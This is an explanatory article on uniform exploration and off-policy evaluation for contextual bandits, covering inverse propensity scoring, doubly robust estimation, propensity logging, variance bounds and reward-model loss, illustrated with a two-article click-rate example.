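# Uniform exploration for unbiased offline evaluation and reward model fitting

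## Why logs of past choices mislead, and what randomising the choices changes

Uniform exploration means choosing among a system's available actions at random, with equal probability, so that the system's records can later show how good each action was. Operators of recommendation, advertising and other automated decision systems use it for offline evaluation, which means using existing records, rather than a trial on users, to estimate how well a new decision rule would perform. They also use it to fit reward models, which predict how well any action would do in any situation. Both tasks need evidence about actions the system did not take, which ordinary operating records lack.

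When a news site shows a reader one headline, its operators learn whether the reader clicked it, but not whether the reader would have clicked a different one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, faced this "partial-label" problem in the logs of the Yahoo! front page. Each entry recorded the user's information, the article shown and whether the user clicked it. If a new rule would have picked a different article for that user, the log doesn't contain the outcome needed to score that choice. Image classification doesn't have this problem, because the label "dog" on a photograph is enough to score any answer a classifier gives.

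A live test would supply the missing data, but Li and colleagues point out that it takes engineering work, puts users' experience at risk and is hard to compare with other tests because online metrics drift. A simulator built from the log doesn't involve users, but it introduces the errors of its underlying model. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that a controlled experiment on ad placement at the Bing search engine typically took a couple of months and required a complete implementation of the change. These drawbacks are the reason for wanting to evaluate changes from existing records.

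### The contextual bandit

The standard model of this situation is the contextual bandit. In each round, the system first sees a context, which is whatever it knows before it acts, such as a user's profile and the time of day, or the text of a prompt. It then takes one of K actions, such as showing one of K articles or giving one of K responses, and receives a reward for that action, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click. In the formal version that Li and colleagues use, every action has a reward in every round, and the context and the K rewards are drawn together from one fixed, unknown distribution. The system sees only the reward of the action it chose.

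A policy is a rule that gives, for each context x, the probability π(a | x) of taking each action a. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), where the actions are fashion items, defines it in the same way. A policy with no randomness in it is the special case where one action has probability 1. The logging policy is the one that was running when the system recorded the data, and the propensity is the probability with which it took the action in the record. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if someone deployed it:

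V(π) = average over contexts x of Σₐ π(a | x) · μ(a, x),

where μ(a, x) is the expected reward of action a in context x. Regret is the reward lost by comparison with the best policy in some class. The class matters. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, restricts the comparison to a known set of policies because, with many possible contexts and no assumptions about rewards, competing with every conceivable rule is hopeless.

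Coverage requires the logging policy to give positive probability to every action that the evaluated policy might take. Without coverage, V(π) depends partly on actions the logging policy never takes, and more data from the same policy will not help estimate that part.

A reward model is a fitted estimate of μ(a, x). Slivkins gives linear regression as an example and notes that the validity of such estimates depends on how well the data satisfy the model's assumptions. A reward model fitted to scores of single actions makes predictions on the scale of those scores. A preference model is a reward model fitted to judgements of which of two actions is better, usually through the Bradley-Terry model. These judgements depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so they do not determine the overall level of the rewards.

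### Two articles, two groups of readers

Suppose a site has two articles, A and B, and that half of its readers are frequent visitors and half occasional ones. Of the frequent readers, 60% click A when they see it and 70% click B. Of the occasional readers, 20% click A and 30% click B. So B is better for everyone, by ten percentage points. The site, however, has been showing A to 90% of frequent readers and 10% of occasional ones, and B to the rest. Over 10,000 visits its log would contain, on average, these counts:

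| | Frequent readers | Occasional readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 2,700 clicks in 4,500 showings (60%) | 100 in 500 (20%) | 2,800 in 5,000 (56%) |
| Article B | 350 clicks in 500 showings (70%) | 1,350 in 4,500 (30%) | 1,700 in 5,000 (34%) |

An editor who relied on the last column would show A to everyone. The site's click rate would then fall from 45%, the value of the logging policy, to 40%. Showing B to everyone would raise it to 50%. A's figure is high because nine in ten of the readers who saw it click a lot on anything.

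A reward model fitted to this log has the same error. If its only input is the article, the best fit predicts 56% for A and 34% for B. These predictions match the recorded averages exactly, so checking them against the log would not reveal that each is 16 points away from the rate among all readers.

If the site instead chooses between the articles by flipping a fair coin, each article goes to 2,500 frequent and 2,500 occasional readers. A gets 1,500 clicks from frequent readers and 500 from occasional readers, which is 40% of its showings. B gets 1,750 and 750, which is 50%. The plain averages are now correct and rank the articles in the right order.

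The two middle columns of the table give the right answer even without the coin, because the log records which group each reader belongs to and nothing else influenced both the choice of article and the click. With real logs, we can seldom be sure that everything that influenced both was recorded. Bottou and colleagues give two cases. The first is a comparison of treatments for kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Doctors had preferred the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%).

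Their second case uses three hours of Bing traffic to test whether a strong ad at the top of the page helps or hurts the ad below it. They compared 2,000 pages where the top ad had a low predicted click probability with 2,000 where it was high. The second ad drew clicks on 6.2% of pages with a weak top ad and 7.5% of pages with a strong one, which suggests that a strong top ad helps. But when they split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click probability, the difference reversed in both groups. The second ad did better below a weak top ad than a strong one, by 5.1% to 4.8% in one group and 18.1% to 15.6% in the other. They think this is probably because searches with commercial intent raise clicks everywhere on the page. They don't trust the reversed result either, because another unconsidered variable could reverse it again. The doctors were in a much better position because they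 knew that stone size had guided their choices.

### Random choice in trials and surveys

Randomised trials solve the problem by assigning treatments at random, for example by coin flip, so that the choice is independent of stone size, age and any unmeasured cause. For this reason, Bottou and colleagues call randomised experiments arguably the only correct solution. A site that picks articles at random runs the same kind of trial on every visit.

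Survey statisticians developed a related idea for estimating a population total when they can interview only part of the population. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, date modern sampling theory from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who showed the advantages of random sampling within strata over the then popular attempt to assemble a miniature copy of the population. The step that matters most for logged decisions came later, when Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave each sampled unit a weight inversely proportional to its probability of entering the sample. Hansen and Hurwitz had published an analogous result for sampling with replacement in 1943. With such weights, estimates can be unbiased even when units have unequal chances of selection, provided that every chance is known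 and none is zero.

A log of decisions fits this description closely, because each context has K rewards and the system samples one of them. The inclusion probability is called the propensity, and the rule that it cannot be zero is called coverage. A log without randomisation resembles what survey statisticians call a nonprobability sample, such as an opt-in online poll, where the selection probabilities are unknown and the sample is likely to be selective. Collecting more data does not remove the selection bias. De Waal and Scholtus observe that as such samples grow very large, selection bias matters more and sampling variance matters less.

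### Uniform choice, epsilon-greedy and other randomisation

Uniform exploration on every decision gives each of the K actions probability 1/K in every context. It is the simplest scheme to analyse, since plain averages are unbiased, and it covers every policy anyone may later want to evaluate. But while it lasts, the operators must ignore everything they know about what users like.

Most live systems that explore therefore do so on only some decisions. The most common rule is epsilon-greedy, which picks uniformly at random among the K actions with probability ε and otherwise follows a default policy, usually the one already in production. The default action has propensity 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other action has propensity ε/K. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that used this rule on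 the MSN homepage with ε at 33%.

An epsilon-greedy site would produce the two-article log if its default policy showed A to every frequent reader and B to every occasional one, with ε at 20%. A frequent reader would then see A with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and an occasional reader would see it with probability 0.1, as in the table. So plain averages over a whole log can mislead even when the log contains plenty of randomness. If the site marked the 2,000 or so visits on which it chose uniformly, an analyst can average over those visits alone and get 40% for A and 50% for B. If it recorded the propensities, the analyst can use all 10,000 visits through inverse propensity scoring, which here means counting a click with propensity 0.1 as ten clicks and a click with propensity 0.9 as 1.11. Article A then has 2,700/0.9 + 100/0.1 = 4,000 clicks per 10,000 visits, or 40%, and the same sum for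 B gives 50%. Neither calculation uses the reader's group, so both work even if the log doesn't record it.

The second calculation works with any randomisation, uniform or not, as long as coverage holds and the log contains the probabilities. A common alternative is SoftMax, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(τ·score), where the score is a model's estimate of the action's reward. At τ = 0 the choice is uniform. As τ grows, the highest-scoring actions take up more of the probability, but every action keeps a probability above zero. Agarwal and colleagues say that for best performance, the randomisation should not be uniform.

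Whether that advice is right depends on how much the designer knows beforehand. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that uniform choice is minimax optimal, meaning that it has the smallest worst-case error, when the designer knows neither the rewards nor the policy to be evaluated. Such knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In their simulation with 10,000 actions, the policy under evaluation chose among the ten best, and a logging policy that chose evenly among the ten actions with the highest estimated rewards needed only 1,000 observations to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniform ones. But that logging policy never chose the other 9,990 actions, so its log could not have been used to evaluate a policy that favours any of them.

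### Recording the probability at the moment of choice

Every scheme except fully uniform choice relies on the recorded propensity, so it must be correct. Agarwal and colleagues log each decision as a context, action, reward and propensity (x, a, r, p). The system logs the context, action and propensity when it acts. The reward often arrives seconds or days later by a separate route, and a shared key joins it to the rest. On MSN, the join waited a fixed ten minutes for a click. The wait is fixed because feedback comes sooner for some actions than for others, and a log that accepted rewards as they arrived would temporarily favour articles that attract quick clicks.

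An analyst can't reliably work out p afterwards from the policy's code, because the inputs will have changed. MSN's servers received a new model every five minutes, and other processes updated features such as browsing history and click statistics. In the two-article example, suppose an occasional reader clicks A when its propensity is 0.1, so the click should count as ten. A month later the same reader visits daily, and recalculating from the current profile gives 0.9, which reduces the click's weight to about one. The error is largest for rare choices, which carry the most weight.

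Logs can also be wrong when someone overrides the algorithm's choice. MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story into place after the algorithm had chosen another, and a typical system would log the story that finally appeared with the probability of the one the algorithm chose. Agarwal and colleagues also report cases in which engineers accidentally stored the propensity among the context features, where a learning algorithm could use it as a predictor. Their remedy is to have the same software draw the random action and log it. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016) describes a platform that can similarly return the propensity along with a requested action.

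For older logs without propensities, *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) proposes estimating them by regression, with a lower limit to keep the estimates from getting too close to zero. The method can be applied even to systems that never randomised. If a site showed one ad all Monday and another all Tuesday, with equal traffic, one can treat each ad as having had probability 0.5. This assumes that visits on the two days come from the same distribution, and a large news story on Tuesday would violate this assumption. Propensities recorded from real randomisation do not require it. Slivkins points out that the estimate remains valid in a changing environment if read as the policy's performance over the period of the log, which may not predict its performance afterwards.

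## The mathematics of estimating a policy's value from randomised logs

The two-article example used a simple case of inverse propensity scoring (IPS). For the general case, suppose a log holds n events, each with a context x, an action a, a reward r and a propensity p(a | x). To estimate the value of a target policy π, meaning the policy under evaluation, IPS gives each event the weight w = π(a | x) / p(a | x) and averages the weighted rewards:

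V̂(IPS) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

The weight is above 1 if the target policy takes the recorded action more often than the logging policy did, and 0 if the target policy never takes it.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value over all possible logs equals the true value. IPS averages n terms, so we only need to show that a single term w·r has expectation V(π). The proof below follows *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu et al., 2017). D(x) is the probability of context x, μ(a, x) is again the expected reward, and p̂ is the propensity recorded in the log, which may differ from the true propensity p.

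1. The log contains action a in context x with probability D(x)·p(a | x). Because the system drew the action at random given x, the draw carries no further information about the reward, and the average reward in such events is μ(a, x). So E[w·r] = Σₓ D(x) Σₐ p(a | x) · [π(a | x) / p̂(a | x)] · μ(a, x), where the inner sum covers only actions with p(a | x) above zero.
2. If the recorded propensities are correct, p and p̂ cancel. This leaves Σₓ D(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · μ(a, x), still over the actions that the logging policy could take.
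3. If coverage holds, the actions missing from that sum all have π(a | x) = 0, so adding them changes nothing. The sum over all actions is V(π).

The proof also shows how large the error is when a condition fails. If the log records twice an action's true propensity, that action contributes half of what it should to the estimate. If the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy takes, IPS in effect gives that action a reward of zero. IPS needs no reward model because the proof does not depend on how rewards vary with context.

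The logging policy may also change as data come in. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) allows each event's propensity to depend on everything recorded before it. The three steps then apply to each event given its past, provided the log records the probability used at that moment.

Under uniform logging every propensity is 1/K. If the target policy is deterministic, the weight is K when the logged action matches the target's choice and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is K times the total reward on matching events, divided by n. With 20 possible actions, 100,000 events and a target policy with a true click rate of 5%, about 5,000 events will match and about 250 of those will have clicks, which gives an estimate of about 20 × 250 / 100,000 = 5%.

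### How much the estimate varies

The variance of one term is the expectation of its square minus the square of its expectation. Write s(a, x) for the mean squared reward of action a in context x. An event with that action has probability D(x)·p(a | x) and a squared weight of π²/p², so one factor of p cancels:

Var(V̂) = (1/n) { E over x of [ Σₐ π(a | x)² · s(a, x) / p(a | x) ] − V(π)² }.

Most of the variance comes from small propensities in the denominator. With uniform logging and a deterministic target policy, the sum is K times the mean squared reward. Clicks are 0 or 1, so squaring them changes nothing, and the variance is (K·V − V²)/n. In the example, this is (20 × 0.05 − 0.0025)/100,000, which gives a standard error of 0.0032. The 95% confidence interval for the click rate is about 4.4% to 5.6%.

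In a live test, every event comes from the target policy and every weight is 1. The variance is V(1 − V)/n, and the standard error for 100,000 visits is 0.0007. To reach the same standard error, the random log would need 21 times as many events. A factor of 20 is lost because only one event in 20 matches, and the rest comes from chance variation in the number of matches. If 5,100 events happen to match and 255 of them have clicks, the IPS estimate is 5.1%, although the click rate among the matching events is still exactly 5%.

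### The best probabilities for logging

If the operators know which policy they want to evaluate, they can choose the propensities that minimise the variance. In each context, this means minimising Σₐ π²·s/p over probabilities p that sum to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σₐ π·√s)², with equality when p is proportional to π·√s. The best logging policy therefore takes each action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability times the action's root mean squared reward. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Tucker and Joachims, 2022) derives the same rule with Lagrange multipliers.

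For example, if a target policy splits evenly between two ads with click rates of 1% and 4%, the root mean squared rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, so the logging policy that minimises variance shows the ads with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The resulting estimate has about 10% lower variance than one from logs collected under the target policy. For a deterministic target policy, the best logging policy is the target itself, which amounts to a live test.

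Operators who collect logs seldom know which policies they will later want to evaluate. Suppose the target could be any deterministic policy and every action has the same mean squared reward c. The hardest policy to evaluate is the one that takes the logging policy's least likely action in every context. With K actions, the least likely has probability at most 1/K, so the sum in the variance formula is at least cK. Uniform logging makes the sum exactly cK for every deterministic policy. It therefore minimises the worst case, which agrees with the minimax result of Douglas and colleagues.

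Tucker and Joachims prove a version of this that includes randomised target policies. Their proof minimises an upper bound on the variance, which omits the −V² term. If the actions also have equal mean rewards, V² is the same for every policy, so omitting it makes no difference. If the operators know that rewards differ a lot between actions, uniform logging is no longer best, even in the worst case. For the two ads above, a fair coin gives the 4% ad an s/p of 0.08, whereas showing it with probability 0.8 and the other ad with probability 0.2 gives both an s/p of 0.05.

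In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), logs from the more efficient exploration methods gave poor estimates of a uniformly random policy's value.

*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) considers operators who cannot choose uniformly on every decision. It looks for the logging policy with the smallest worst-case 1/p that still earns at least a share α of the production policy's reward, whatever the rewards are. Each action must therefore keep at least α times its production probability, because it could be the only action that earns any reward. Operators commonly mix the production policy with uniform choice, which can meet this constraint but leaves the worst-case 1/p larger than necessary. If production takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.8, the best such mixture has probabilities 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu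 and Kveton's method instead scales every production probability down to 80% and gives the freed 20% to whichever actions have the least. This produces probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, and reduces the largest 1/p from 4.9 to 3.8. They prove that the method is optimal when nothing is known about the rewards.

Existing logs often contain data from several successive policies. Ordinary IPS, which divides each event by the propensity of the policy that produced it, is unbiased, but adding data can increase its variance. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues give an example with one event from each of two logging policies, only one of which resembles the target. The IPS variance is 64.27 with both events and 4.27 without the event from the dissimilar policy. Their balanced estimator instead divides by the action's average probability across all the logging policies, weighted by the amount of data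 from each. By their formula, the variance with both events is then 12.4. They prove that the balanced estimator never has a higher variance than ordinary IPS. It also makes coverage easier to satisfy, since only the average probability has to be positive.

With this estimator, operators can plan which new data to collect to fill gaps in an old log. Tucker and Joachims choose the new probabilities so that the pooled probabilities come as close as possible to the optimum. For instance, if the target policy uses an article that the old policy never showed, the method always gives that article some of the new traffic.

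### Adding a reward model: the doubly robust estimator

Another way to estimate V(π) is the direct method, which averages the predictions of a fitted reward model μ̂(a, x) for the actions the target policy would take. It tends to have low variance because it doesn't divide by propensities. Its bias is the model's average error on those actions, and a model fitted to a log is often least accurate on actions the log seldom contains.

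The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts with the direct method and uses IPS to estimate and remove its error:

V̂(DR) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ)·μ̂(a, xᵢ) + wᵢ·[rᵢ − μ̂(aᵢ, xᵢ)] }.

Cassel and colleagues suggested an estimator of this form for regression in 1976, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to policies. Let Δ(a, x) = μ̂(a, x) − μ(a, x) be the model's error. The average prediction for the target policy's actions is V(π) plus the average of Δ over those actions. The weighted term is an IPS estimate with r − μ̂ in place of the reward, so with correct propensities and coverage its expectation is minus that average. The two terms therefore sum to V(π) in expectation, however inaccurate the model is.

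If the propensities used in the weights are p̂ rather than the true p, the cancellation is only partial. Repeating the calculation gives

bias of DR = E over x of [ Σₐ π(a | x) · Δ(a, x) · (1 − p(a | x)/p̂(a | x)) ].

The bias contains the product of the reward model's error and the relative error of the propensities. It is zero if either the propensities or the reward model is correct, so the estimator is called "doubly robust". When both are slightly wrong, the product is smaller than either error.

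The two-article log shows both cases. The policy of showing B to everyone has a value of 50%, but the reward model from the previous section predicts a 34% click rate for B for every reader. Among frequent readers, B had 350 clicks in 500 showings, 180 more than the 170 the model predicted. Dividing this excess by the propensity of 0.1 gives 1,800 clicks. Among occasional readers, B had 1,350 clicks in 4,500 showings, 180 fewer than the predicted 1,530. Dividing this shortfall by the propensity of 0.9 gives 200 clicks. The net correction is 1,600 clicks in 10,000 visits, or 16 percentage points, which raises the model's estimate from 34% to 50%.

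Now suppose the log records every propensity wrongly as 0.5, but the model correctly predicts 70% for frequent readers and 30% for occasional ones. The excess is zero in both groups, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate, which equals the model's average prediction of 50%. With both the bad model and the wrong propensities, the excess of 180 and the shortfall of 180 get equal weight and cancel, so the estimate stays at 34%.

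The proof also requires that the reward model does not depend on the events used in the correction. A model flexible enough to memorise those events would have residuals of zero on them, so the correction would be zero even if the model were wrong elsewhere. Dudík, Langford and Li suggest fitting the model on one part of the data and evaluating the policy on the other.

How much DR reduces the variance depends on where the variance comes from. For a deterministic target policy and correct propensities, the result of Dudík, Erhan and colleagues comes to

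Var(DR) = (1/n) { Var over x of μ(π(x), x) + E[σ²/p] + E[Δ²·(1 − p)/p] },

where σ² is the variance of the reward for a given context and action, and p and Δ are those of the target's action π(x). IPS has the same variance with μ² in place of Δ², because it is DR with a model that always predicts zero. A good reward model shrinks Δ but does nothing about σ², the noise in the rewards themselves.

When clicks are rare, this noise is nearly all of the variance. If every reader in the 20-action example has a 5% chance of clicking, E[σ²/p] is 0.95 and a perfect model could remove the remaining 0.0475. The standard error would then fall from 0.0032 to 0.0031. The gain is much larger when rewards are usually high. With a success rate of 95%, the IPS standard error is 0.0135, and a model that predicts 0.95 for every action reduces it to 0.0031.

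### Clipping and self-normalisation

An analyst who accepts some bias can reduce variance by clipping the weights, which means capping them at a constant U. *Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting bias is the target policy's average of (U/w − 1)·μ(a, x) over the actions whose weight exceeds U. Since U/w is below 1 for those actions, the estimate is too low on average whenever rewards cannot be negative.

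In the two-article log, the policy of showing B to everyone has a weight of 10 on frequent readers and 1.11 on occasional ones. Capping the weights at 5 halves the contribution of the frequent readers, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 32.5%. It also reduces the standard error for 10,000 visits from 1.8 to 0.97 percentage points. Capping makes the estimate worse here, because the 17.5-point bias is far larger than either standard error. With fewer than about 80 visits, though, the capped estimate would have the smaller mean squared error. At a fixed cap, the bias doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so the cap should rise with the size of the log.

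Clipping also lowers some policies' estimates more than others. A policy close to the logging policy has few large weights, so its estimate falls little, while the estimate for a policy that makes very different choices falls a lot. Clipped comparisons therefore tend to favour the logging policy. Uniform logs avoid this problem when the target policies are deterministic. Every matching event has weight K, so a cap below K scales all the estimates down by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Lichtenberg and colleagues try to offset the downward bias by also raising very small weights to a minimum. This reduced the total error in a simulation with eight actions and 300 events, but they had no method for choosing the two limits.

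Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂(SN) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The weights have an expected value of 1, so the two denominators agree in the long run. In any one log, the weights may sum to more or less than n, and dividing by their sum corrects for this. With uniform logging and a deterministic target policy, the result is the average reward on matching events, which the replay method of Li and colleagues also computes. In the log with 5,100 matches and 255 clicks, this average is 5.0%, while IPS gives 5.1%. At a success rate of 95%, it also achieves the standard error of 0.0031 without a reward model.

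A ratio of two random quantities is generally biased, though the bias shrinks as the log grows. Under uniform logging with a deterministic target policy, whether an event matches is independent of its context and rewards, so the matching events are a fair sample of what the target policy would have earned. Their average reward is therefore exactly unbiased as long as at least one event matches.

Self-normalisation can fail badly when the propensities are very uneven. Suppose the target policy takes an action half the time, while the logging policy takes it once in a million decisions. A log of 100,000 events has a 90% chance of missing that action. The self-normalised estimate then describes only the other half of the target's choices. An average weight near 0.5 instead of 1 is a sign of the problem, but it doesn't show up in a confidence interval computed from the log. *Large-scale Validation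 of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) reports failures of this kind on advertising logs. Self-normalised estimates often balanced bias and variance better, but when the variance was very high, the average weight was systematically too low and the intervals were unreliable.

### A limit on every estimator

All these methods still need data in proportion to the number of actions, at least in hard cases. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, ask whether a cleverer estimator could avoid this. They fix the distribution of contexts, the logging policy and the target policy, and consider every reward distribution whose mean lies between 0 and R(a, x) and whose variance is at most σ²(a, x). They then look for the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee over this whole class. If contexts have a continuous distribution,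 the weights are not too heavy-tailed and n is large enough, that error is at least

( E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²] ) / (700·n),

with expectations over the logging policy's choices. With uniform logging, a deterministic target policy and constant σ and R, E[w²] equals K and the bound is K(σ² + R²)/(700·n).

The σ² term reflects noise in the rewards, while the R² term remains even without noise. To derive the R² term, Wang and colleagues randomly assign each context-action pair a reward of either 0 or R. When contexts are continuous, the same one never appears twice, so an estimator can't learn the reward of an action that wasn't taken from another visit by an identical user.

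Estimation is easier when the same few contexts recur, as with the frequent and occasional readers. An analyst can then average the rewards separately for each context and action, and the R² term disappears from the bound. Unlike IPS, the direct method with these averages is optimal up to a constant factor. Wang and colleagues argue that real applications, with their long lists of user features, mostly resemble the harder setting. In that setting, IPS and DR both match the lower bound up to a constant factor.

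That constant is large. With 20 actions, 100,000 uniform events and rewards of 0 or 1, the bound implies that no estimator can guarantee a root mean squared error below 0.0006, while the corresponding guarantee for IPS is 0.016. The theorem therefore shows that the unavoidable error grows with K/n, but it doesn't help decide how much data to collect. It also covers only the worst case. Real rewards usually vary smoothly enough with the context for a model to learn something, and DR has a lower variance than IPS once its reward model is moderately good. Wang and colleagues also propose the SWITCH estimator, which limits the effect of large weights by moving between the direct method and DR or IPS.

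### Evaluating many policies from one log

Evaluating a single policy takes 21 times as many visits with the 20-action log as with a live test. But the same log can also evaluate many other policies, whereas each ordinary live test needs its own traffic.

Standard concentration inequalities put the chance that one IPS estimate from a uniform log is wrong by more than t at no more than about 2·exp(−c·n·t²/K), for small t and some constant c. The chance that at least one of M estimates is wrong by that much is at most M times as large, even though all of them come from the same events. To keep this below δ, the log needs

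n ≥ (K / (c·t²)) · ln(2M/δ).

With K actions and M policies, the data requirement grows with K log M, so it increases only logarithmically with the number of policies. Running M separate live tests requires data in proportion to M log M. In both cases, the logarithm comes from requiring all M estimates to be accurate at once. In their paper on the Decision Service, Agarwal and colleagues state this comparison for any exploration policy, replacing 1/K with the smallest probability of any action. With epsilon-greedy at 33% and 20 actions, that probability is 0.0165, so the guarantee requires about three times as much data as with uniform choice.

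For the running example, the table gives the number of visits needed to estimate every policy's click rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence in all of the estimates at once. The figures use the normal approximation and assume that every policy has a click rate near 5%.

| Policies | One uniform log, 20 actions | Separate live tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 660,000 | 31 million |

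The random log starts to need fewer visits than separate A/B tests at about 21 policies. For a million policies it would need 1.2 million visits, less than twice as many as for a thousand. Agarwal and colleagues cite a more favourable figure, a billion policies evaluated with the data of 21 A/B tests. The 21 appears to be the natural logarithm of a billion, 20.7, rounded up, in which case it leaves out the factor K.

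The bound holds for policies chosen without looking at the log. An analyst can also use it to search a fixed class of M policies for the one with the highest IPS estimate. Slivkins shows that, under uniform logging, the chosen policy's regret relative to the best in the class is at most of the order of √(K·ln(M/δ)/n). But that policy's IPS estimate tends to be too high because the search favours policies that were lucky in this log, so Slivkins advises setting aside separate data for the final evaluation.

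Comparing two policies can take far less data than estimating each one's value. On a uniform log, events where both policies would choose the same action add nothing to the difference between their estimates. If two policies disagree in 10% of contexts and the click rate is about 5%, the standard error of the difference is 0.0014 with 100,000 events. A live test with 50,000 visitors per policy would have the same standard error, because most visitors would get the same action under either policy and their clicks would still add noise to the difference.

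Live tests can also be made more efficient, so M separate tests are not the strongest alternative to a random log. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) applies importance weights inside an ordinary A/B test and reports large reductions in error when the two policies are similar. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) describes a live comparison of several policies in which each observed reward is used to evaluate every policy that would have made the same choice. Many companies use both offline estimates and live tests. According to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), they typically use offline estimates to narrow down the candidates and often base the final decision on an A/B test.

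### Sequences of decisions

So far, each decision has had no effect on later ones. In medicine, a treatment usually affects the patient's later condition, and therefore the context for the doctor's next choice. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues point to this as the main difference between sequential treatment plans and contextual bandits. They describe contextual bandits as a special case of a more general problem that Precup, Sutton and Singh studied in 2000.

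Consider a sequence of H decisions with a reward at the end. The probability of a particular sequence under the target policy is the product, over the H steps, of the probability of the context given everything before it and the probability π(aₜ | xₜ) of the action. Under the logging policy it is the same product with p(aₜ | xₜ) in place of π(aₜ | xₜ). When we divide one by the other, the probabilities of the contexts cancel, because the patient or user responds to a given history in the same way whichever policy produced it. The weight of the whole sequence is therefore the product of the weights of its steps:

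w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H.

The proof that IPS is unbiased then works as before, with whole sequences in place of single actions and with coverage required at every step. The variance grows very quickly, though. With uniform choice among K actions and a deterministic target policy, a sequence has weight K^H if all its actions match and 0 otherwise. With 20 actions and a 5% success rate, 100,000 sequences give these results:

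| Decisions in the sequence | Expected matching sequences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.0032 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.063 |

With three decisions, the standard error is already larger than the 5% that the analyst wants to estimate. If some rewards arrive before the last step, the analyst can multiply the reward at step t by only the weights up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. If actions don't affect later contexts, as when each visit to a news site comes from a different reader, the analyst can treat each decision as a separate event and avoid multiplying weights across decisions.

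## How loss on the chosen action bounds loss on every action

We can use a log to measure a reward model's prediction error on the actions the system took, but a policy built on that model may take different actions. If the system chose uniformly at random, the measured error also limits the model's error on the other actions, and the limit depends on the number of actions.

### The factor K

Let ℓ(a, x) be the model's average loss on action a in context x. The loss can be any measure of error that is never negative, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward. The chosen-action loss averages ℓ over the actions the system took. The all-action loss adds up ℓ over all K actions in each context, then averages over contexts. Under uniform exploration,

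chosen-action loss = E over x of [ Σₐ (1/K) · ℓ(a, x) ] = (1/K) · all-action loss.

The all-action loss is therefore exactly K times the chosen-action loss. This relies on choosing actions at random, which makes each action's events a fair sample of all contexts.

The model's loss under any policy π is the average over contexts of Σₐ π(a | x) · ℓ(a, x). No probability exceeds 1 and no loss is negative, so this sum is at most Σₐ ℓ(a, x). The model's loss under π is therefore at most K times the loss measured on the log, even if π takes the action with the largest loss in every context.

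For every reader, the two-article site's reward model predicted a click rate of 56% for A and 34% for B. For frequent readers, the true rates are 60% and 70%, so the squared errors are 0.0016 for A and 0.1296 for B. For occasional readers, the true rates are 20% and 30%, so the two squared errors are swapped. The all-action loss is the sum of the two squared errors, which is 0.1312 in both groups. If the site chose articles by coin flip, its average loss on the chosen article would be half of that, 0.0656, and doubling it would give the all-action loss.

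The site's actual log consists mostly of cases where the model is accurate, with A shown to frequent readers and B to occasional ones. The model's chosen-action loss on this log is 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.1296 = 0.0144, about a ninth of the all-action loss. If the site switched to showing B to frequent readers and A to occasional ones, the model's squared error would be 0.1296. That is nine times its loss on the log, but less than twice what its loss would have been on the coin-flip data.

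As with the doubly robust estimator, the events must have played no part in fitting the model.

### Unequal probabilities

Suppose the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least p in every context. Each term of the chosen-action loss is then at least p·ℓ(a, x), so

all-action loss ≤ chosen-action loss / p.

This is an inequality because the system may take some actions more often than the floor requires. With epsilon-greedy at 5% and ten actions, each non-default action has probability 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the factor is 200. In the two-article log, the floor is 0.1, so the factor is 10, close to the actual ratio of 9.1.

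For a given policy, the factor is its largest IPS weight. In the epsilon-greedy log, this is 1.05 for the default policy, 20 for a policy that chooses uniformly, and 200 for a deterministic policy that ever departs from the default.

Inverse weighting turns the bound into an estimate. Divide each event's loss by its propensity and average:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ).

As with IPS, this estimate of the all-action loss is unbiased if every action has a positive probability. It needs the exact propensities, whereas the bound needs only their minimum. The estimate also works when operators label only a random fraction of decisions, as long as they multiply each propensity by the probability of labelling.

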